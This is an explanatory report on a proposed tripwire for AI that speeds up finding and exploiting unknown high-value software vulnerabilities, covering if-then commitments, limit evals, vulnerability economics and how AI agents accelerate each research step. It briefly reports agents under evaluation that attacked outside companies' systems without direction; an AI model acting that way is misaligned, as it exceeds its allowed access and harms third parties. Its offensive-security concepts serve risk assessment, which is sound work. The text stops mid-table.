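# The tripwire for AI that speeds up the discovery and exploitation of high-value, unknown software vulnerabilities

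## What the tripwire says and the terms it uses

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a program's security, for instance by reading private data or taking control of the machine. Finding such flaws in well-defended software takes skill and a lot of time. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed that AI developers decide in advance what they will do if an AI system makes the search much faster. Karnofsky was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

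Karnofsky uses "tripwire" to mean a capability, named in advance, that triggers agreed safeguards when an AI system has it. The paper sketches six candidates: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for persuasion, one for the automation of AI research, and two for cyberattacks. The narrower cyber tripwire covers AI capable of "dramatically accelerating" the pace of finding "novel, high-value vulnerabilities, exploits, and/or combinations". An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve a forbidden effect. The combinations are exploit chains, in which several exploits together defeat successive layers of protection. In the paper's opening summary, Karnofsky describes the same tripwire as accelerating "discovery and/or exploitation". Under either wording, a system that only finds vulnerabilities and leaves people to write the exploits could trigger the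 tripwire.

Karnofsky gives no number for "dramatically" in his main text. For thresholds of this kind, he generally puts illustrative figures in footnotes, as examples that a company or regulator can adjust to its own tolerance for risk. The speed-up can be expressed as an acceleration factor, r₁/r₀, where r₀ is the number of novel, high-value findings that a group of researchers makes without AI in a given time and on a given budget, and r₁ is the number that the same group makes with AI in the same time and on the same budget. A team that goes from two findings a year to ten has a factor of five. Measurement can't settle whether five is dramatic, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

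### The commitment behind the tripwire

A tripwire is the "if" in an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes such a commitment as a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place once a model shows a certain capability, and to delay deployment or further development if the safeguards aren't ready. Without the delay clause, a developer could acknowledge that its safeguards weren't ready and release the model anyway.

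His worked example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and must store its weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can do neither should not even keep the model.

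The conditional form is also politically useful because people can sign the same text whether they expect the capability next year or never. Those who doubt it will arrive expect to pay for little beyond some testing. By late 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks along these lines, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since proposed the same structure for automated AI research. Under its proposal, computing power and staff would move to other work once an activity passes a risk threshold.

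The "then" for the vulnerability tripwire begins with an inquiry. A model that finds flaws quickly may help the people who patch them at least as much as it helps attackers, so Karnofsky suggests that the developer study both effects intensively before deploying the model widely or building a stronger one. Depending on the findings, the developer may need protection against misuse and theft that holds even against state-backed groups. Crossing the tripwire would therefore not automatically rule out release.

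### How the tripwire fares on Karnofsky's criteria

Karnofsky sets five criteria for a good tripwire, and this one meets them unevenly.

The tripwire needs a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how a widely deployed model with the capability, and without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces. He writes that vulnerability discovery and exploitation alone "do not clearly pose major risks", because software makers may use the AI to find and patch their flaws first, and an attacker needs far more than an exploit to do serious damage. But he worries that if valuable exploit chains became plentiful enough, including chains built on zero-click vulnerabilities, which work without any action by the victim, defenders might not be able to release patches fast enough. A state program that had stolen a model's weights could also build up a private stock of exploits.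 The security technologist Bruce Schneier, writing in 2026 after such systems had appeared, expects attackers to find and automatically exploit flaws in all kinds of systems, and defenders to use the same tools to find and patch many of the same flaws. The threat model therefore holds only if patching falls behind for a while, which depends on defenders as much as on AI.

The tripwire should also require safeguards that are hard to build, since developers need no commitment for ones they can put in place at once. This criterion is the easiest to satisfy. When Karnofsky wrote, users could still "jailbreak" commercial models by finding patterns of dialogue that made them break their rules, and nobody had a dependable remedy. Protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service also takes long preparation. Safeguards are harder still to design in this particular field because a model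 that refused every request to generate exploits would deny help to defenders. *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, points out that defenders can use exploit generation to work out which vulnerabilities are most severe.

Karnofsky wanted tripwires to cover capabilities that might emerge relatively soon, and he thought vulnerability work "arguably plays to the strengths of large language models". The 2026 essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that the work suits AI agents because an attempted exploit clearly works or fails, and an agent will keep trying for as long as its user wants. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) warned more generally that many risks from AI had not yet emerged but could emerge quickly. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously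 unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user directed it to. This is a developer's account of its own model and doesn't state how much the model speeds up the work, but it is enough to show that "relatively soon" was a reasonable guess.

The case for this tripwire is weakest on the damage criterion. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. In principle, he says, the safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of any delay to useful applications. The damage must also stay high after society reacts. For example, AI that helped fraudsters might do limited harm because early cases would push banks to improve their fraud detection.

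Karnofsky argues that annual damages for this tripwire could plausibly reach tens of billions of dollars, based partly on the estimated $10 billion cost of the 2017 NotPetya attack. That figure is relevant to the lower threshold but does not reach the $100 billion one. It is also a yearly total, which may be the sum of many separate attacks, whereas the thresholds describe a single catastrophe. Karnofsky's earlier paper said that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete disasters better than harms that build up over many smaller incidents. A long series of moderately costly break-ins would therefore fit the framework poorly, even if the total were very large.

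Karnofsky concedes much of this. He writes that it is "at least plausible" that the risk justifies heavy investment in safeguards, but that the overall case is probably weaker than for some other risks in the paper. He says the same of the broader cyber tripwire. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. Both companies had already published frameworks of the kind he recommends, so these ties are relevant when weighing his view of those frameworks.

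### Limit evals

The remaining criterion is that a tripwire's description should guide the design of a limit eval. An eval, or evaluation, is a test of what an AI system can do. A limit eval is the hardest practicable test of a tripwire capability, by which Karnofsky means the hardest that developers could in principle build and run within about a year. For vulnerabilities, he suggests giving researchers early access to a model and seeing whether they discover and exploit vulnerabilities significantly faster.

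Most evals in 2024 were far easier than the dangerous task itself. Easy evals work well while models are weak, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about a subject can hardly do expert work in it. Once models pass them, though, the results show neither safety nor danger. Limit evals are meant for that stage. A model that passes one might still lack the capability, since success in a controlled setting does not guarantee success in the real world, but developers have no practical harder test that could show this. Karnofsky concludes that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the capability is present and act on it.

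A team can build any quick test, as long as it can argue that a model must pass that test in order to pass the limit eval. Failing the quick test is then evidence that the model has not reached the tripwire.

All of this reasoning depends on getting the model's best performance. Karnofsky notes that a model may seem to lack a capability and then show it after different prompting, further training or access to more tools, so he wants experienced researchers to have the time and resources to try seriously to draw it out. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) argues that evaluations of exploitation may miss capabilities that an AI agent has if they end when the agent stops by itself. Its experiments used disclosed and patched vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Tests sometimes overstate capability too, because a model may pass by recalling a similar task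 from its training data. Because evals generally set easier tasks than the one that matters, Karnofsky also suggests a buffer, with safeguards coming into force when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) works on a related refinement, in which developers make thresholds easier to apply by watching for capabilities that come before them.

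### Why matching a human expert is the wrong test

Karnofsky's broader cyber tripwire concerns AI that could raise a moderately resourced state program to the level of the top intelligence services in remote operations. He mentions in particular stealing AI model weights and disabling critical infrastructure at scale, which require many skills besides finding flaws. The standard is still human performance. In the test, staff like those of a second-rank program use the AI against partners who have agreed to be targets, attempting attacks that top programs have carried out successfully.

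Karnofsky's vulnerability tripwire concerns AI that goes "far beyond the human state of the art" in a much smaller field. An AI that matched a first-rate vulnerability researcher in skill, speed and cost would barely change the worldwide rate of discovery. But the rate could jump if a system no more skilled than a competent researcher ran cheaply in thousands of copies. A contest between one model and one expert would miss this difference, so the test has to measure findings per unit of time and money, with and without AI.

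### One flaw from coding error to installed patch

The remaining terms are easiest to explain by following one invented flaw over time. In 2019 a programmer at a phone maker writes the part of the operating system that displays pictures. The code copies each picture's caption into a reserved stretch of memory, but the programmer forgets to add a check that the caption fits. For years the only symptom is an occasional crash when a phone receives a damaged file. But the error is a vulnerability, because an attacker could craft a picture that makes the phone run the attacker's instructions.

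On March 1, 2026, a security researcher notices the missing check. The phone maker does not know about it, so the flaw is a zero-day vulnerability, meaning one unknown to those who could fix it. She has no exploit yet and may never have one. *ExploitGym* lists unexploitable vulnerabilities among the possible reasons for AI agents' failures.

Two weeks later she has a working exploit, but it gives her control of only the picture viewer. The phone is a hardened target, meaning software with modern layered protections, and its operating system confines each app to its own compartment. To take over the whole device, she needs a second vulnerability, in the code that enforces the compartments, and an exploit for it. Together the two exploits make a chain. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Casey Ellis (2026) makes similar distinctions in the market for vulnerabilities and exploits. He separates the defect,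 the validated way of turning it into a capability, the complete chain, and access to a target's data. Different buyers pay for each, and he thinks several old disputes about prices come from confusing them.

On March 16 the researcher reports the picture flaw privately to the phone maker, which prepares a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. On May 1 the company releases the patch and publishes the details. The flaw now has a public entry, usually called "a CVE", in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Security workers call it coordinated disclosure when a flaw is first reported privately and then published once a fix exists.

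From May 1 the flaw is an n-day vulnerability, meaning one that has been disclosed, and usually patched, but is still present on some machines. Some researchers prefer the term "one-day". *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated networks, sorts the agents' unexpected findings into one-day and zero-day vulnerabilities. A phone owner who installs the update on June 10 does so 40 days after the patch came out and 101 days after the researcher found the flaw. In this report, patch delay means the time from discovery to installation, because the phone was open to attack throughout. Some people count it from the release of the patch instead. Other owners never install the update. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Not All Mitigations Are Created Equal*, known flaws with existing patches are the risks that defenders hear about every day, and defenders are still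 not very good at patching.

A real case from 2026 went nearly the same way. *The vulnerability bottleneck has moved*, by the newsletter writer evahill1, recounts that the finders of Copy Fail, a nine-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel, reported it privately, and that it received a CVE and a patch before publication. Then, as the company behind the Ubuntu operating system issued its advisory, a hacker group flooded the company's servers with traffic. The attack took down its main site and the mirrors that distribute its software, so for a time one of the usual ways to get the patch did not work.

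"Zero-day" is also used for a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is public, even if the maker already knows about it. Suppose that a spy agency also knew about the missing check in the invented example and used it against a journalist on April 10. The phone maker had known of the flaw since March 16, so it was no longer a zero-day in the sense of being unknown to those who could fix it. Analysts who track attacks would still record an exploited zero-day, because no patch was public yet. Anthropic uses the word for unknown flaws in its claim about Mythos Preview. WeLiveSecurity (2026), the news site of the security company ESET, uses it for exploited flaws when it reports that Microsoft's July 2026 patches included "zero-days under active exploitation".

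Karnofsky's word "novel" fits the sense that refers to unknown flaws. Without the spy agency, the researcher's discovery on March 1 would still have counted toward the rate that the tripwire concerns, but the number of exploited zero-days would have stayed at zero.

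## Why unknown and high-value vulnerabilities are counted apart

A newly discovered flaw is most useful against a target that installs every patch. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research organisation RAND, explains that attackers use zero-day vulnerabilities against organisations that keep their software up to date. An organisation that patches slowly can already be attacked through older flaws, so a new one adds less to its risk.

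Users have no patch to install against a zero-day, and security tools that look for traces of known attacks have no pattern to match. A zero-day also keeps working until somebody else finds it, a victim notices the attack, or the maker happens to rewrite the faulty code, whereas an n-day vulnerability loses targets as owners update their software.

Defenders can still limit the damage. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the slides for a conference talk on the RAND study, Ablon recommends physical isolation, containment and upgrades to newer versions, and warns that antivirus software and virtual machines won't necessarily stop these exploits. Layered protection also helps, because it forces attackers to chain several exploits together. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of zero-days exploited in 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found that browsers accounted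 for less than 10 percent of them. They take this as a sign that browser hardening works, but add that attackers may also have become better at hiding. Defenders who miss a break-in may still notice what the intruder does next, such as copying files in bulk. Intruders are harder to spot on routers and firewalls, because most of these devices can't run the usual monitoring software.

### Degrees of novelty

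Finding a vulnerability without a hint is evidence of skill, while a vulnerability that is new to defenders is dangerous because they have no fix for it. Usually a finding is new to both the finder and the defenders. The tripwire concerns what an AI system can do, so an evaluator mainly needs evidence of skill, but the danger is the reason for having a tripwire. Distinguishing the two kinds of novelty helps when a case is unclear.

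Suppose an open-source project corrects a flaw in its public code on Monday and releases the new version on Friday. For four days nobody can install an official update, but anyone who reads the correction can work out what was wrong. An AI system that writes an exploit by reading the correction has done something dangerous, but it hasn't discovered the flaw. If it found the flaw in the older code without seeing the correction, that is evidence of skill at discovery, even though the maintainers found it first. The danger continues after the release because, as Chauvin points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, attackers can reconstruct a flaw from its patch, which exposes everyone who hasn't installed it.

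A flaw that another researcher has already reported privately is a similar case. Google's own staff found a flaw in Chrome's speech-recognition code on January 17, 2015, and the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes flaws on to software makers, reported the same one on February 5. The later finding was independent, so it should count as evidence of skill, but it would have been worth little to an attacker because Google already knew about the flaw. An evaluator who throws out every duplicate will underrate a capable system, and the error will grow as more people search with such systems and find the same flaws.

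A practical test for variants of known flaws is whether the existing patch stops them. In 2015 researchers disclosed a group of flaws in Stagefright, Android's media library, including a zero-click flaw that let attackers hijack a phone with a crafted media message. The patch for that flaw left many related flaws open, and other researchers later found several of them more than once. Each was new to defenders and needed its own fix. But the first disclosure had shown everyone where to look, so a variant is weaker evidence of skill than a flaw in code that nobody suspected.

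A model may recall a flaw described in its training data rather than discover it. The flaw could still be dangerous if the description was in an old forum post and nobody ever fixed the code. An evaluator would then record a serious risk but little or no evidence of skill at discovery.

Karnofsky's wording includes new "combinations", so a chain can be novel even if every flaw in it is old. Such a chain normally fails against an updated machine, because one patched flaw is enough to break it. It can still work if it uses flaws that the maker knew about but left unpatched because they looked harmless. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) expect an intelligence organisation to have the engineering skill to build a working exploit out of low-value flaws, and Ablon advises attackers to revisit flaws that people thought unexploitable. A reasonable rule is to count a new combination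 if it works against a fully updated target.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the records of a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits. They call the group BUSBY and treat it as a stand-in for a state program. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 against products from 64 makers. Microsoft (55) and Linux (39) were the most common targets. Only 127 exploits had dates good enough to analyze lifetimes.

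Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. The researchers therefore used a Kaplan-Meier estimate, a method also used in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end. By this estimate, a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years of discovery, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. The average lifetime was 6.9 years, calculated from an exponential curve, which assumes that a flaw's risk of exposure does not change with age.

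To measure how often outsiders found the same flaws, the researchers divided the 14 years into equal intervals. At the end of each interval, they calculated the share of BUSBY's stock that other people had found and published, then removed those flaws before continuing. The median share was 5.7 percent for one-year intervals and 0.87 percent for 90-day intervals. With all 14 years as a single interval, the share was 40 percent. A rediscovery rate is therefore of little use unless its time interval is also given.

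The Intercept (2017) reported that the study found no pattern to which exploits lasted. Software makers didn't fix severe flaws sooner than minor ones, or flaws in widely available programs sooner than others. Ablon's slides put the lack of statistically significant results down to limited data, so severity may still make a difference.

People in the exploit trade have disputed the long lifetimes. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, gave a figure closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years, in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Ellis thinks that 6.9 years almost certainly overstates how long a flaw lasts under 2026 conditions, though he calls this mean a median. Neither offers a dataset to counter RAND's, but their objection is plausible because most of RAND's data come from years when far fewer people were looking for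 flaws.

Herr and colleagues studied rediscovery using software makers' records. They collected 2,679 vulnerability reports, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many described a flaw that someone else had also reported.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
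| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures from October 2017. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) had acknowledged two mistakes in the version published that July. Some of the supposed duplicates in Chrome's database turned out to be repeat reports from one person or from Google's automated testing system, so the team checked them again by hand. The low rate for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, may be due to how its records credit discoveries. Two parties found its Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but the records credit only one.

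The gap between the studies is widest over short periods. Within three months, the rate was 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android, against less than 1 percent in RAND's data. The results differ partly because the studies counted different events. RAND's researchers measured how often other people publicly disclosed flaws that one skilled group held privately, while Herr and colleagues counted any two parties reporting the same flaw to the software's maker. Herr and colleagues could observe such repeat reports only between the first report and the patch, since hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public. That short window probably makes their rates too low.

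The samples also contained different kinds of flaws. A professional team had picked BUSBY's flaws for use in operations, and most were in closed-source products. The flaws in Herr's sample came from open-source code that many people were searching, often for rewards, and some may not have been exploitable. Figures that the company Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues fit this explanation. In its reward programs, researchers found the most severe flaws more than once 16.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.1 percent for the next level down. RAND's sample is therefore probably the better guide to the flaws that the tripwire concerns, but it is small, and outsiders can't check it because the data are secret.

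Both studies miss cases where someone else finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, because those finds appear in neither public disclosures nor reports to the maker. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government stockpiles worry most about foreign services making such secret finds.

### What faster searching does to a secret

If everyone searches faster, people should find the same flaws more often. Suppose outsiders have a constant yearly chance p of finding and publishing a secret flaw. If they all search k times as fast, that chance becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With RAND's 5.7 percent and a fivefold speed-up, it rises to about 25 percent a year. This assumes that the extra effort covers the code in the same way as before.

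An exploit may keep working after someone else finds the same flaw, because the new finder may keep it secret. But Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* explains that each rediscovery makes the software's maker more likely to learn of the flaw, so some flaws "go stale" much sooner than others. Frequent updates also make an exploit harder to keep working, even if nobody has rediscovered the flaw. Ellis estimates that, on the hardest targets, keeping an exploit chain working comes to cost more than finding and building it did within 12 to 18 months.

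As both sides search more, the number of flaws that attackers as a group can use first rises and then falls. If a program has 1,000 flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find the same share x, and the defenders fix all that they find, the attackers are left with 1,000 · x(1 − x) usable flaws. That is about 48 flaws if each side finds 5 percent, 250 at 50 percent, and about 48 again at 95 percent. Garfinkel and Dafoe reached the same general result in 2019, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). Further investment by both sides helps the attacker when both have invested little, because the attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, but it helps the defender when both have invested a lot, because a system that doesn't change contains a finite number of flaws.

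Chauvin thinks AI is moving the search from the sparse end of this range toward the dense end. He adds that attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which would favour defenders more than my assumption of independent shares allows. Attackers can counter this by concentrating on code they know defenders haven't tested, as they already do with fuzzing (automated testing that feeds a program junk data until it crashes). New code also brings new flaws, so the supply never fully runs out.

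If AI multiplies discoveries by five, attackers' stock of usable vulnerabilities may grow by much less, or shrink, depending on how many of the same flaws defenders find and how fast they fix them. The tripwire's acceleration factor measures what the system can do, so the size of the stock needs a separate estimate.

### Severity, price and access

Karnofsky doesn't define "high-value". A vulnerability can workably be defined as high-value if it gives strong access to widely used or well-defended systems, and is scarce and sought after for that reason. Each of the three available measures covers part of this definition.

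Severity scores rate a flaw by what it would let an attacker do. In Google's scheme for Chrome, a critical flaw lets an attacker run any code on the underlying machine, with the user's privileges, while the user browses normally. A high-severity flaw lets the attacker run code as another website or impersonate it. Such scores are easy to obtain and exist for thousands of flaws, but organisations define the levels differently, and Ablon warns that CVE entries don't always describe severity accurately. The top rating is also too common to identify scarce flaws. Chauvin counts about 4,000 vulnerabilities rated "critical" in 2025, against about 240 that the American cybersecurity agency CISA added that year to its list of flaws known to be under attack. Scores also rate each flaw separately, so they don't reflect the value of several modest flaws used together.

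Exploit prices come closer to measuring scarcity. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* surveys the price lists that buyers had published by early 2026. One comes from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that buys zero-day exploits and resells them to institutional clients. Its 2024 program has a budget of $30 million and gives a price range for each type of target, including one for a complete zero-click chain against the iPhone.

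These are offers to buy, so they show that a broker is looking for such an exploit, but not that anyone has sold one at that price or that one exists. A broker may advertise a high figure to attract sellers and then pay less for an unreliable exploit. Real prices can also be higher than the listed ones. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) quotes a passage from RAND's report about a research firm whose prices were three to five times those on the published list of Zerodium, another broker. The same passage explains that the buyer often sets the price, however long the work took. Cheap searching therefore need not lower prices at once. *Failure got cheap* (Vauda) contrasts an AI search that made 1,000 attempts for less than $20,000 with the prices that top-end exploits still command.

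The remaining measure is reach (the number of machines an exploit works on) multiplied by access (the degree of control it gives). This measure is the closest to the harm the tripwire is meant to prevent, but somebody has to choose the weights, including how many ordinary laptops equal one controller in a power station.

The gap between a flaw's price and its use by spies is clearest for edge devices, the routers, firewalls and similar equipment between an organisation's network and the internet. TrendAI finds that buyers offer much less for flaws in these devices than for other exploits. Yet Charrier and colleagues report that edge devices and security appliances were the focus of just over half the zero-day exploitation that they attributed to state espionage groups in 2025. Prices may be low because the flaws are easy to find, since many come from basic mistakes such as failing to check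 input. An evaluator who chose flaws by price would leave out some of those that spies use most.

Severity scores can also understate what a chain of phone flaws is worth. Each of the two flaws in the picture-viewer chain described earlier might get only a middling score, but a buyer would offer far more for the working chain than those scores suggest.

### A worked example

Ellis values an exploit by multiplying factors, so a weakness in any one of them lowers the exploit's value. His factors include reliability, the completeness of the chain, and how little the victim has to do. The table combines these three with reach and access. All the numbers are invented, but those for the last three factors stay within the ranges he suggests.

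| Factor | One minor flaw | Zero-click phone chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, in millions of devices | 2 | 100 |
| Access gained, from 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Reliability | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Completeness of the chain | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Freedom from user action | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Score (all five multiplied) | 0.003 | 80 |

A search that finds 400 of the minor flaws scores 1.2 in total, while one that finds only the phone chain scores 80. Even if every minor flaw were present on 100 million devices, the 400 together would score 60. But the result depends on the weights. If those widespread flaws also gave twice as much access, they would score 120, more than the phone chain. Evaluators should therefore set the weights before they see any findings, so that they can't choose weights that give the answer they want.

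Adding up the scores gives a value-weighted count, which can replace the raw count in the acceleration factor. Suppose a team finds 100 minor flaws and one phone chain in a year without AI. With one AI system, it finds 500 minor flaws and one chain. The raw count rises from 101 to 501, an acceleration factor of almost five, but the weighted count rises only from 80.3 to 81.5, or about 1 percent. With another system, the team finds the same 100 minor flaws and five chains. The raw count rises only from 101 to 105, while the weighted count rises almost fivefold. A tripwire set on the raw count would therefore miss the dangerous second system and go off for the harmless first one.

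Raw counts also depend on how many vulnerabilities each attack uses. Charrier and colleagues note that several of the mobile exploit chains discovered in 2025 used three or more, which raised the year's total without adding to what attackers achieved. If a phone maker adds another layer of protection, attackers need another flaw, and the count rises even though phones have become safer.

The weighted count rests on a handful of rare findings, so one lucky discovery in a short trial can look like a great acceleration. *Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026) describes a benchmark from the security company ZeroPath that avoids counting. It gives AI agents the source code of current software, without internet access or hints about known flaws, and checks only whether they manage to run their own code on the target remotely. Any score above zero is meant to be treated as a warning. A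 single success would be strong evidence that an agent can find a valuable flaw by itself, but it would not show how much faster researchers could work with the agent's help.

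## How AI could raise the rate of discovery and exploitation

Finding and exploiting a vulnerability takes several steps, from choosing a program to making an exploit work every time. AI can raise the rate of findings by making any of these steps faster or easier. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier argue that AI agents are useful if they excel in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. An agent here is a language model that can read files, run commands and use the results to decide what to do next.

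### From a target to a working exploit

A researcher who chooses the wrong program can lose weeks on it, and one person can study only a few programs closely. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Clark) reports evidence that human teams do better with a breadth-first process, looking at many targets before going deep on any. AI agents make it easier to search broadly because an operator can point hundreds of copies at different programs at once. People still usually choose the programs. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the public evidence, found that by mid-2025 agents could discover and confirm flaws in an assigned target without human help. Its evidence that agents can also choose targets dates from July 2026, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI turned to outside companies' systems without direction and exploited unknown flaws in them.

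The next step is to suspect that some piece of code is wrong. In the picture viewer described earlier, that meant noticing that nothing checked the length of a caption. People are limited here by how much code they can read and keep in mind. An agent reads much faster, but it still uses many of its tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for, on reading. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) analyzed 200 runs in which agents looked for flaws in open-source programs. Locating and understanding code took 43.1 percent of the tokens, and reasoning about what could be wrong and what input would trigger it took another 17.3 percent. More of the failures came from that reasoning than from reading. Agents kept fetching the same code and still couldn't connect the input they controlled with the conditions that would make an operation unsafe.

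Many suspected flaws are not real, so the researcher has to check each one, usually by building an input that makes the program misbehave. An agent can run the program and see what happens, which is more reliable than trusting its own confidence. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, a system for JavaScript engines in which one agent writes test programs and revises them until the engine shows a visible fault. Another agent reruns the test and checks whether the fault appears only with security features switched off. Automatic checks can still mislead. In Lu and Chen's baseline runs, OpenAI's Codex agent crashed the flawed program in eight of ten tasks, but the patched version ran normally on the same input in only five of those eight. The other three crashes may have come from different flaws.

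A crash by itself gives an attacker no control. The attacker must first turn the flaw that caused it into a limited ability, such as reading or changing memory that should be off limits. This takes specialist knowledge of how the program arranges its memory, and a lot of trial and error. AI agents can do the trial and error in parallel, with each copy testing a different idea.

On a hardened target, the researcher then has to chain that foothold to others. Few people know every layer of a modern phone well, and the chain fails if any link is missing. An agent with an even chance of solving each of three links would complete the chain in one attempt out of eight on average. If attempts were independent, thirty of them would give a 98 percent chance of at least one complete chain. But if the agent can't solve one of the links at all, repeated attempts won't complete the chain.

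Finally, the exploit has to work reliably on machines that differ in version, settings and recent activity. A failed attempt may crash the target and alert its owner. People find this testing tedious, but an agent can repeat it overnight and correct each failure. Access to the right devices may then become the main limit, since testing an exploit for a phone requires either that model or a simulation of it. Schneier on Security suggests that if the whole sequence became short enough, attackers could do their vulnerability research during an operation instead of months in advance.

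### Fuzzers, static analyzers and language models

Security researchers had automated parts of this work long before language models, with tools such as fuzzers. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) explains that a grey-box fuzzer records which parts of the code each of its generated inputs reaches, and uses this feedback to reach deeper into the program. Developers can add sanitizers, extra checks that turn a silent memory error into a visible failure. A fuzzer would probably find the picture viewer's flaw by trying a very long caption. White-box fuzzers instead treat the input as a set of unknowns and solve for values that make the program follow each path through the code.

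Static analyzers examine code without running it. They look for known bad patterns, or trace data from the point where an outsider can supply it to an operation where it could do harm. Broad patterns produce many false alarms, but narrowing them makes the analyzer miss the same mistake when it is written differently.

Both kinds of tool need a general sign of error, such as a crash or a matching pattern. Logic errors often show no such sign. Suppose an online shop lets a customer claim the same refund twice. The program runs without crashing, and each line of code looks normal. To spot the error, someone has to know that a refund should happen only once. A language model may infer this from the names in the code, the documentation, or the way similar shops handle refunds.

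Logic errors matter for hardened targets too. Park and Yun cite Google's V8 team, which found that vulnerabilities in its JavaScript engine are rarely simple memory errors and are mostly logic errors that an attacker can turn into memory errors. AFuzz starts from a past flaw, works out the underlying mistake and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. In one case, the past flaw was that a V8 compiler stored a count in too small a space. AFuzz found the same mistake in another V8 compiler, which had different-looking code and had to be reached through a different programming language. A fuzzer given the old trigger would have tried variations on it, and a pattern written for the first compiler would not have matched the second.

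In about a month, working from some 750 past flaws, AFuzz found 40 bugs in V8, three of which other people had already reported. Park and Yun also ran Fuzzilli, a leading fuzzer for JavaScript engines, for 72 hours, and it found none. This supports the claim that models can find bugs that fuzzers miss, but the comparison favors AFuzz. AFuzz ran for much longer, and Google fuzzes V8 continuously, so the remaining bugs were mostly ones that fuzzers are bad at finding. The count of 40 is also a poor measure of AFuzz's ability to find high-value flaws. Only four of the bugs earned a reward from Google, $35,000 in all, and many of the others made V8 break the rules of JavaScript without an obvious security effect.

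AFuzz also depended heavily on examples of past flaws. With about $1,000 of model use at each of three effort settings, it found nine confirmed flaws in total when it started from these examples and two when it didn't. Old reports for closed-source software such as Windows contain little detail, so they give this approach less to work from.

Models are also expensive to run. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that one model-based tool, RepoAudit, cost an average of $172.77 per project and could take more than 13 hours. Many fuzzers try over a thousand inputs a second at little cost, so combining the methods makes sense. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes ChatAFL, which uses a model to get the grammar of a network protocol so that a fuzzer can send messages the program won't immediately reject. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) uses a model to identify suspicious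 code and guide a fuzzer's search. It found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and maintainers had confirmed 26 of them.

### How a slow step caps the acceleration factor

The acceleration factor, the ratio of findings with AI to findings without it, can be calculated from the separate steps. Let fᵢ be the share of a researcher's time that step i takes without AI, and let sᵢ be the number of times faster AI makes that step. A finding that used to take h hours now takes h × (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …), so the factor is

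r₁/r₀ = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)

Computer engineers call the same relation Amdahl's law.

Suppose discovery takes 60 percent of the time and exploitation 40 percent. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but doesn't speed up exploitation, the overall speedup is 1/(0.06 + 0.40), or about 2.2 times. Even instant discovery would raise it only to 1/0.40, or 2.5 times. If AI makes both ten times faster, the overall speedup is ten times.

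The next table splits the same 60 and 40 percent into six steps. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Share of time without AI | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI, as a share of the old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | 5% | 2× | 2.5% |
| Forming a suspicion | 40% | 20× | 2.0% |
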